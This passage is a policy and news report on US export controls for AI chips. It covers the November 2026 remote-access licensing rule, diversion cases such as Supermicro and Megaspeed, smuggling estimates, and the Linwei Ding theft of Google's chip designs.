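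The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS judges that these do not pose the same threat. But recommenders run on the same chips as language models, and a customer could switch between them without moving any equipment, so the operator has to know both who its customers are and what they are running.

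BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.24 case by case, without a presumption of denial, so officials can approve a large rental to a Chinese company if they think the customer is safe.

### Five countries and an exemption

A separate part of the November rule applies the place test. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to this list. The rule also restores an older licence requirement for two other country groups, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

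Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the exporter reports the shipments. If Google and a Malaysian company build identical data centres next to each other in Johor, only the Malaysian company's chips need a licence, which gives American cloud firms a commercial advantage. The exemption does not apply to section 744.24, so Google would still need a licence to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies.

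BIS also said that countries that "tolerate evasion" might face consequences including restrictions on their exports to the United States, further licence requirements, and Entity List designations for the people and companies involved.

### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so 758 of them total 11,994,592 and a 759th would put the total over the limit. For Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip with a TPP of 36,000, the maximum is 333. Operators usually rent out whole servers of eight chips, so they can provide 94 H100 servers or 41 B200 servers to Chinese companies without a licence under this section. If they use Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks, they can provide four.

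A Japanese company that runs a single data centre in Osaka with 5,000 H100s can rent 94 servers to a lab in Beijing without a licence. It must still trace the ownership of its other customers, because a second Chinese tenant with one server might take it over the limit, and it must check for resellers. If it later connects the site to another of its data centres, it has to count both together.

If the Beijing lab asks for a 95th server, the operator must get a licence before agreeing. Read literally, the rule also affects the operator's chip supplier, because it covers any controlled chip destined for such a data centre, even one meant for a Japanese customer. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

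A Malaysian company with the same building in Johor would need a licence for its chips from the start, even if it had no Chinese customers.

The threshold is low compared with the largest training runs. At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But many useful models take far less computation to train. The same chips could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months. A company could also rent 700 chips in each of ten unconnected data centres and use them to run finished models, because copies of a model serving different users can run almost independently. The threshold therefore hinders training very large models much more than running them.

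### Should the rules cover renting at all?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A rented H100 does the same calculations as one the customer owns, so if the aim is to limit a rival's computing power, it makes little sense to regulate buying chips but not renting them. Renting may even suit a Chinese lab better, because someone else provides the building and electricity, and the data centre may have Blackwell chips that are too powerful for BIS to license for China under its case-by-case policy.

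The opposing argument is that the government should prefer Chinese companies to rent chips rather than buy them. A chip in Shanghai is permanently out of American reach, whereas the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer's access within minutes. The government can press the owner to do so if relations get worse or evidence of military use emerges. The owner also knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, which is more than BIS usually knows about a chip inside China.

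The argument works better for running models than for training them. A company that runs its chatbot on rented chips loses the service when the owner cuts it off, but a lab that trains a model on them keeps the weights. If training takes two months, an operator that becomes suspicious in the third month is too late to stop it. The Diffusion Rule's red flag addressed this problem. The November rule distinguishes between running and training only in its exemption for recommenders.

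Supervision also depends on the owner, who may not want to do it. Operators can see how heavily a customer uses the chips, but they can't always tell what it is calculating, and they often promise not to look. A Malaysian data centre operator that gets half its revenue from one Chinese client has a strong reason not to ask questions. Before November 2026 it had no duty under US law to ask them, so the supposed advantage of renting was mostly theoretical. A licence could make it real, because BIS can attach monitoring conditions and revoke its approval.

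Opponents can also point out that customers who are refused will look for another supplier. Some Chinese companies will rent data centres that use Huawei's chips, and their spending will help Huawei improve those chips. How much this matters depends on whether Huawei can make enough chips to meet the demand. If it can't, Chinese companies will have less computing power for as long as the shortage lasts.

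A threshold with case-by-case licences is a reasonable compromise between these positions, provided that BIS issues licences with useful conditions. BIS would lose the chance to supervise Chinese customers abroad if it refused nearly every application, and the rule would produce little except costly paperwork if it approved nearly all of them without conditions.

### How industry and the affected countries responded

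Lenders reacted before BIS had published anything. On November 13, with new controls expected and a smuggling investigation under way, banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about US$30 billion) (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

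Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but that projects with mainly Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. A Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project thought up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia might never be built. He said operators reserve large amounts of electricity early to secure the price, sometimes with half of it meant for Chinese clients, and accept that they may pay a penalty for what they don't use. Some of that capacity was therefore speculative, and the rule would not be to blame for all of the cancellations.

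Singapore's ministries said on November 17 that they were studying the rule (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026), and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use their chips. He expected the effect on Singapore to be manageable, and said that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore are only passing through (CNA, *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*, 2026). If so, sales figures overstate how much computing power Singapore has, and the chips' transit through the country shows why American officials worry about where they go next.

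Malaysia has more at stake, and its response has been more mixed. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data centres on November 18 to comply, but wanted Washington to clarify how the licences would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties. He said Malaysia had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports by data-centre tenants. The government later told operators not to do business with Megaspeed or six related companies. The United States had blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm, over suspected diversion.

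On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His examples were mostly about factories that make chips in Malaysia, whereas the November rule is mainly about data centres that use them, so his statement leaves it unclear how far Malaysia would go in policing Chinese companies that rent computing power there.

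Johari also said that day that Malaysian officials lacked proper records of who was buying Nvidia's chips, and that he had asked the United States for a list. He asked how Washington could expect enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). The new licence requirement should produce much of that information, since exporters must name the buyer when they apply. But the applications go to BIS in Washington, and they will not cover chips that reached Malaysia before the requirement existed.

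## Diversion: how lawfully sold chips reach forbidden buyers

Malaysian officials have poor records of who buys Nvidia's chips, partly because most arrive legally. Nvidia sells to a server builder, the builder sells to a data-centre company or a reseller, and until November 2026 most Malaysian buyers needed no American licence. Diversion starts when someone in that chain sends the servers to a prohibited place or user.

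In diversion, a seller willingly sells chips that end up with a party that could not lawfully receive them without a licence, which nobody obtained. The destination in the sale papers may be false from the start. For example, a Malaysian company might order servers for its own data centre after secretly agreeing to ship them to Shenzhen. The destination may also be true at first and change later. A real data centre in Johor could lose its customers and sell its servers to a dealer, who then ships them to Shenzhen. In that case, the original seller may have had no way to foresee the diversion.

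### What prosecutors have to prove

To convict someone under the Export Control Reform Act, prosecutors must show that the person acted wilfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. A company that sold servers to a Malaysian buyer when no licence was necessary broke no rule by selling them. It is responsible for a later violation only if it knew, in the broad sense that export law gives the word, that one was coming. Prosecutors therefore rely heavily on private messages, false documents and evidence of concealment to show what people knew.

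The Act's maximum prison sentence is 20 years. Prosecutors often add charges of conspiracy to smuggle goods and conspiracy to defraud the United States, each of which carries up to five years, as in the case described in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

BIS can also impose civil fines, and it does not have to prove that a company knew it was breaking the rules when it exported without a required licence. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending $126 million of chipmaking machines to a listed Chinese company through its Korean subsidiary. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The German firm Bosch, which reported its own violations,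 agreed in June to pay half the value of the sensors and software, worth $72 million, that it had supplied to Huawei and its affiliates. Neither case involved AI chips, but the difference in penalties gives a chipmaker a strong financial reason to report its own violations before BIS discovers them.

### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution concerns Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. They allege that the three used a South-east Asian company, identified only as "Company-1", as a false customer. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice alleges that at least $510 million worth reached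 China between late April and mid-May 2025, but gives no total for the whole period.

As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an analysis of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

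According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. At eight chips per server, 2,107 servers would hold nearly 17,000 chips. But 2,107 is the number of servers Company-1 claimed to have, and nobody has proved in court that all of them left. When the Justice Department announced the charges, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", while the department referred to thousands of replicas.

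Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). He has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang is still at large. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did.

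Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro or Nvidia. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says the three men deceived the company, and its independent directors have opened an investigation. If the allegations are true, one of the company's founders was undermining the work of its compliance staff.

### Smaller cases and the common pattern

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, compares the Supermicro case with three others. The table combines these accounts.

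| Case | Goods | Value | Intermediaries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro (New York) | Servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips | $2.5 billion sold to Company-1; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks | A South-east Asian company and outside brokers | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Earthmade Computer (Los Angeles) | Servers | $300 million | A Californian reseller shipping through Kuala Lumpur | Allegations; case dates from October 2026 |
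| Hao Global (Houston) | H100 and H200 chips | $160 million, including attempted exports | A Texas shell company buying from a North Carolina supplier | The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor (Tampa) | 400 A100s exported; agents stopped 50 H200s | $3.89 million in payments from China | A Florida company posing as an estate agency, with shipments through Malaysia and Thailand | Allegations; case dates from November 2025 |

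EconoTimes reports a fifth case and a total of 14 defendants. A judge excluded key evidence in one of the five cases, so convictions are not certain even when prosecutors have seized chips or traced money.

In August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. At eight chips per server, those 74 would hold about 590 chips. That is enough to matter to a company running models for customers, but far too few to train a leading model.

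In these schemes, a company with a plausible name and little real business typically places the order, the papers name an end user outside China, and a firm or broker in a third country handles the onward shipment. In a Los Angeles case, the papers seemed valid when the goods left the United States because the stated destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, did not then require a licence. BIS introduced a licence requirement for both countries in November 2026, which removes this advantage, but someone willing to lie to a seller may also lie on a licence application.

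The intermediary can look ordinary and may order from a respectable server builder at a normal price. The best warning sign is often an order too large for the buyer's business, such as 400 AI chips for an estate agency.

### Megaspeed, from its first purchases to the Senate

The largest suspected diversion by far involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud firm that reportedly acquired more chips than most countries have. The case has produced no conviction. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026), the firm acquired between $4.6 billion and $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2023 onwards, including more than 136,000 GPUs.

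The size of the purchases proves little by itself, so investigators have to establish who really controlled Megaspeed and where the servers went. Its suppliers would have needed a licence if the company had an ultimate parent in China, and so would anyone who moved the chips there. If the chips stayed in South-east Asian data centres and Chinese companies rented them, that was remote access, which US law did not restrict until November 2026.

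The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after what it called "suspicious activity", according to *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026). In February 2025 the Singapore police began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies. The police suspected false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. The two governments seem to have investigated separately for about four months. Singapore learned of the American interest only on June 24, 2025, when BIS officers came to check Megaspeed's servers, according to *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026).

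American investigators asked Nvidia in May for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over with a criminal investigation, and the Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at that department's request, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported. By November 11, 2026, there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia. The United States has since blacklisted Megaspeed, an administrative step that needs no conviction. Megaspeed describes its business as lawful.

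The Megaspeed case became a crisis for Nvidia because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until 2025. He says it began in late 2024, which would mean it overlapped with the investigation and with Nvidia's decision to stop selling to the company. Some American officials suspect that she had ties to Chinese intelligence. Two sources told Reuters that the evidence so far pointed to someone who shared information rather than a trained spy. Reuters could not verify the reports of espionage, and Beijing rejects them. The Singapore police did not investigate her for spying. They found too little evidence to charge her over the declarations, but warned her for giving them information she knew was inaccurate and barred her from returning.

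Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, 2026. Eleven days later the board voted unanimously to bring him back, citing input from the US government that left it confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *'I can't wait to get back to work'*). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang later told senators President Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and Vice President Vance had offered to have officials reassure the board. The administration was thus offering reassurance about Nvidia's chief executive while its Justice Department was still investigating one of Nvidia's customers. The board's statement was about Huang personally and does not settle whether Nvidia's chips went to China through Megaspeed.

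House lawmakers questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and two days later he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, were both hostile. Warren accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to justify his sales to China, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

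### What Huang said in 2025 and in 2026

In May 2025 Huang told reporters in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He added that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons, so nobody would carry it off in a backpack. If the Supermicro allegations are right, smugglers used freight companies to send $510 million worth of servers to China in the few weeks around that remark.

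At the Senate Banking Committee hearing, Jensen Huang told Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." But he expressed "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers do not send chips to China, CBS News reported, and said he did not believe Megaspeed had done so. Defending his record, he said, "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

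The two positions are hard to reconcile as descriptions of the evidence. Three months before the Taipei remark, Singapore had charged three men with fraud in a widely reported case involving servers. The charges were evidence that someone was lying about where servers were going, though not proof that any had reached China. It is easier to believe that Huang was sincere, particularly if nobody had shown him the details. Commerce requested Nvidia's records on Megaspeed in the same month as his remark, but the government has not disclosed which came first.

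Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was also carefully limited. In it he said he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer that Nvidia thought was sending them on to China or would do so. Under the export rules, however, a seller can have knowledge of a violation without believing that one will happen, if it is aware of a high probability of one or has chosen not to find out. The statement could therefore be true and still leave Nvidia open to liability.

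A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). The Banking Committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on December 17, though he has promised to attend. The letters could help establish who was responsible for the continued sales. If the department warned Nvidia in 2024, the company kept selling to a suspect customer for months. If the department asked its first questions in May 2025, Nvidia cut Megaspeed off within weeks, and the department let the sales continue while it investigated.

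Huang told Warren that he could not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about chip smuggling, and that as far as he knew, no law enforcement agency had asked him to preserve or hand over records. This may not contradict the Commerce Department's account, since a request to the company might not have reached him. But it would be odd for a chief executive not to know about an official inquiry into billions of dollars in sales.

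### How many chips have been diverted

Nobody has a reliable count. The published figures range from about ten thousand chips to several hundred thousand, and they measure different things.

The most recent figure is Dennis's total of about $974 million for the four American cases, published in November 2026. Megaspeed's reported purchases imply a price of around $35,000 per chip, including the server, so the total would represent roughly 28,000 chips. It mixes completed shipments in one case, attempted exports in another, and payments received in a third. It also counts only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers that Company-1 bought. If all of those servers went to China, the Supermicro case alone would involve more than 70,000 chips. Dennis's total is still the best-documented figure, and it is close to a minimum because it includes only schemes that investigators discovered and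 prosecutors thought they could prove.

Ferreira's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (September 2026) reports on an investigation that put sales of restricted chips to China in the billions of dollars. The unnamed source's figure of hundreds of thousands of chips for the subsidiary gap doesn't belong in a smuggling total, because those chips may never have entered China and the sellers may have thought the sales were legal.

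The *Financial Times* estimated in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government restricted the H20. At $35,000 each, $1 billion worth would be about 29,000 chips. The newspaper based its estimate on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals.

The best-known estimate of chip smuggling is one that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published in June 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. The range is wide because little was known about the smuggling, and they had to infer the total from reported cases and other partial evidence.

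Much of the disagreement comes from how the estimates treat undetected smuggling. A tally of court cases leaves it out, while anyone estimating the total has to assume how much escapes notice, which no one can check directly. The true total would be twice the tally if investigators catch half of all diverted chips, and ten times the tally if they catch a tenth. The Supermicro case is a reason to suspect the lower detection rate, because an alleged scheme of this size ran for more than a year at a company with its own compliance department.

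Findings about Megaspeed could change estimates of chip diversion to China more than any new estimation method. The company reportedly bought 136,000 GPUs, close to Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate of diversion for all of 2024. If investigators found that most of those chips had gone to China, the higher estimates would look realistic. If they found the chips running in Malaysia, one of the main reasons to believe those estimates would be gone.

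For comparison, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s under licence by August 2026. The servers in the $510 million allegation would hold around 15,000 chips at the same price. So for much of the period since 2022, smuggling may have supplied China with more of Nvidia's best chips than licensed trade did.

### Who should know where the chips go

Four parties could keep track of a chip after it leaves the factory, and each has a different reason for not doing so.

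The reseller is closest to the final user and usually knows the most about them. It is also the party most likely to be involved in diversion, as prosecutors allege Company-1 was, so a duty that rests only on the reseller does little to prevent it and mainly gives prosecutors someone to charge.

The server builder knows who ordered each machine and where it was delivered. It can ask to see the data centre, and Supermicro's staff did. BIS told sellers in its May 2025 guidance to check whether a customer has the power, cooling and space for the chips it is ordering, but false leases can defeat this sort of check. Builders also have much thinner profit margins than Nvidia, and losing a $2.5 billion customer would hurt. The allegations against Liaw suggest that compliance staff need protection from their own sales executives, for example by reporting directly to the board.

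Nvidia often sells to the builder without ever meeting the final customer. But it makes nearly all of these chips, so it could notice a pattern of orders spread across several builders that none of them would notice alone. It also provides the software updates and repairs that large customers need. It can therefore see more of the market than any builder, and it has more money to spend on checks. Whether Nvidia has checked carefully enough is disputed. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) says that in October 2026 American officials had reportedly identified gaps in its checks on customers.

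Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. He listed new measures at Nvidia, including a chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on national security and export controls. The company has also developed software to help detect smuggling.

Huang is right that a company cannot stop diversion alone. Nvidia can't search a warehouse in Malaysia, tap a broker's phone or read intelligence reports about a customer's owners. If the government suspects a buyer but keeps quiet to protect its investigation, the seller may keep shipping in good faith. But this excuses Nvidia only for what it could not have discovered. A supplier should look closely at a young company that orders more than 136,000 GPUs, whether or not the government has written a letter. Nvidia also created its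 new compliance posts after the scandal, although it had been selling controlled chips since 2022.

The state has legal powers that companies lack, and only it can compare a customer's records with intelligence. But its reach is limited. BIS inspectors need a foreign government's consent to visit a site, and the check at Megaspeed was voluntary. Prosecutors allege that in December 2025 Company-1 showed Commerce Department inspectors at its warehouse the same replicas it had used against Supermicro's auditors.

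A sensible arrangement would make the maker and the builder jointly responsible for large orders, since they profit from the sale and can refuse it. The government would have to warn them about suspect buyers. A maker that ignored a warning would then have knowledge in the legal sense, but it would have a much better defence if it had never been warned. The risk is that someone inside the company who is helping the smugglers could pass the warning on to them.

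### What Singapore and Malaysia have done

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does prosecute lies told on its territory. If a company tells a supplier in Singapore that servers are for its own use and then sends them elsewhere, the offence is fraud by false representation, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences of this kind. Such a case may be easier to prove than an American export-control case, because prosecutors need to show that a statement was false and dishonest but do not have to show that the chips exceeded US thresholds.

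But the police depend on evidence from abroad. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained in November 2026 that Supermicro had provided "limited cooperation" in the Megaspeed investigation. Singapore asked the American authorities for help with the company in July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September, with little result. American prosecutors may have been reluctant because they were preparing charges against people at Supermicro, though neither government has given that as the reason. The six other people under investigation in the Megaspeed case have all stayed out of Singapore since the investigation began.

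Malaysia has gone further in one respect: since July 2025 it has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. In November 2026 it also instructed data centres to avoid Megaspeed. A smuggler who deceives a server builder will probably not apply for a Malaysian permit either, but shipping without one is an offence in itself. Prosecutors can therefore act without first finding a false statement, provided that customs officers can recognise an AI server when they inspect one.

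## Theft of chips and chip designs

Unlike smugglers, who pay for servers, thieves take them, or the secrets used to make them, without the owner's consent. How much a foreign rival gains depends on what the thieves take.

Finished chips provide a fixed amount of computing power. Fifty stolen servers would hold 400 chips, worth about $14 million at $35,000 per chip. If they were H200s, they would take about 20 years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, although they could run a trained model for paying customers. The buyer would have to replace them when they wore out.

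A secret chip design can be copied any number of times, but it is useless without a factory to make the chip. Because of the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, a Chinese company with a stolen design would probably have to use a Chinese factory with older technology instead of TSMC.

A manufacturing process is the sequence of hundreds of steps that turns a silicon wafer into chips. A stolen process could help a rival make its own chips indefinitely, which makes it the most valuable of the three. But the process depends on particular machines, and China cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced processes need.

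### Stolen servers and cargo

CargoNet, a company that collects reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada, estimated 2025 losses at nearly $725 million, about 60% more than in 2024. Some thieves break into trailers, while others pose as legitimate trucking companies and drive away with the goods. The total covers everything from food to electronics, so it does not show how many AI servers were stolen.

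Thieves have stolen similar hardware. In October 2021, thieves in California stole a truckload of gaming graphics cards with Nvidia chips. In December 2017 and January 2018, burglars took about 600 Bitcoin-mining computers, worth nearly $2 million, from data centres in Iceland. Icelandic police asked China about 600 similar machines that Chinese police had seized in Tianjin, but did not establish that they were the stolen ones. Neither case involved chips that were under export control at the time, and investigators linked neither to a foreign government.

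A foreign state has little need to steal shipments of AI chips when it can buy them through front companies. Supermicro's co-founder and two others allegedly diverted $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks of 2025, equal to about 70% of CargoNet's estimate of cargo theft losses for the whole year. Buying through a front company also provides new machines without anyone reporting a crime, whereas the manufacturer can look up a stolen server's serial number if someone asks for a repair. Some stolen AI servers may still have gone abroad unnoticed, but an eight-chip machine is worth around $280,000, which is enough reason for ordinary criminals to steal one.

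### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The best-documented case of AI chip design theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software for the company's supercomputing data centres and had permission to read confidential documents about the hardware.

The first indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes four groups of secrets. Two covered the architecture of the fourth and sixth versions of Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The third covered Google's GPU systems, and the fourth covered the software that assigns work to thousands of chips at once. Prosecutors later added other secrets, including a custom network card. Some of the chip blueprints were meant to reduce Google's reliance on Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for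 stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The reported size of the theft grew during the case. In the 2024 indictment, it was more than 500 files. By 2026, the government counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated only 105 of these, with about 2,400 pages, as trade secrets.

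Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. An expert witness for the defence found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from the 105 documents, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anyone, or that he had opened the files after uploading them.

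The expert's doubts about the TPU designs are reasonable, since Ding had no factory to make the chips. The material on connecting thousands of chips was probably more useful to him. In early 2023 he and the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that had hired him as chief technology officer, discussed buying a large number of AI chips, preferably Nvidia A100s or H100s, and building a supercomputer from them. Exporters already needed a licence to send either chip to China. Stolen knowledge of how to connect chips would have made smuggled or stockpiled ones more valuable.

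### How Google found out

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Matt Linton, who works in Google's security team, testified that this removed the authors' names and folder details that the monitoring software looked for. The software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day. If it had flagged only one in a thousand, Google's staff would have had 6,000 to check every day.

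The uploads continued from May 2022 until the spring of 2023 without Google noticing. Ding spent almost five months of that period in China. When he returned to China in late 2023, he gave his employee badge to an intern, who swiped it to make it appear that Ding was in the office. The indictment describes a Google system that compares where employees use their badges with where they log in, but it did not catch him.

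Google became suspicious in early December 2023, after Ding uploaded 66 more files. An investigator questioned him by video on December 8, while he was in China. The investigator closed the case after Ding said he was not planning to leave Google and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files.

Three weeks later, someone outside the company told Google that Ding had presented his own start-up, Zhisuan, to investors in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within an hour, locked his laptop the next morning and found the earlier uploads in its logs. It referred the case to the FBI on January 5, 2024. Agents searched his home the next day, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so if he had left, prosecutors might never have been able to try him.

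Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats was "horrific". That criticism seems harsh for the first uploads, which Ding had disguised well, but it is fairer for the December inquiry, because the investigator already had a suspect and the logs that later exposed him.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, requires the thief to intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and to intend or know that the theft will harm the owner. Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent that it controls.

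Both offences apply only if the owner took "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret, so the Ding indictment describes Google's guards, cameras, badges and staff training at length. A company that leaves its designs unprotected cannot rely on the Act, but the Act does not require perfect security.

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of theft in March 2024 and expanded the case in February 2025 to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. They did not charge him with breaking export law. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts after less than three hours of deliberation. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

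On August 20, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft. He did so mainly because the government's theft case was about uploads in 2022 and 2023, but the evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. In those months Ding sought investment from a state-owned company and applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found that by then Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

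Ding had also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when the evidence of his intent was stronger. But Chhabria said at a hearing that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a separate theft. The espionage case therefore failed partly because of how prosecutors framed it.

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a fine of $25,000, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports $2,500. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google suffered no actual loss (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026).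 Ding is appealing.

The maximum sentence was ten years for each count of theft and 15 for each count of espionage, but an espionage conviction can bring a much shorter one. In an earlier case, a Californian court convicted Hao Zhang of both offences and sentenced him to 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*.

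The government then turned to sanctions, which do not require a criminal conviction. On October 19, 2026, it sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities belonging to MiraclePlus, the Beijing start-up investor that had backed Zhisuan. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five entities' shares or bonds. The government acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2023, which covers those who benefit from a significant theft as well as the thieves.

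MiraclePlus probably has more to lose than Zhisuan, which had two full-time employees in late 2023. Yet at the trial, prosecutors presented MiraclePlus as one of those Ding had deceived. They alleged that he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice president to give himself a reference. The State Department may have evidence that the jury did not see, but there is little public evidence of MiraclePlus's part in the theft.

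### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

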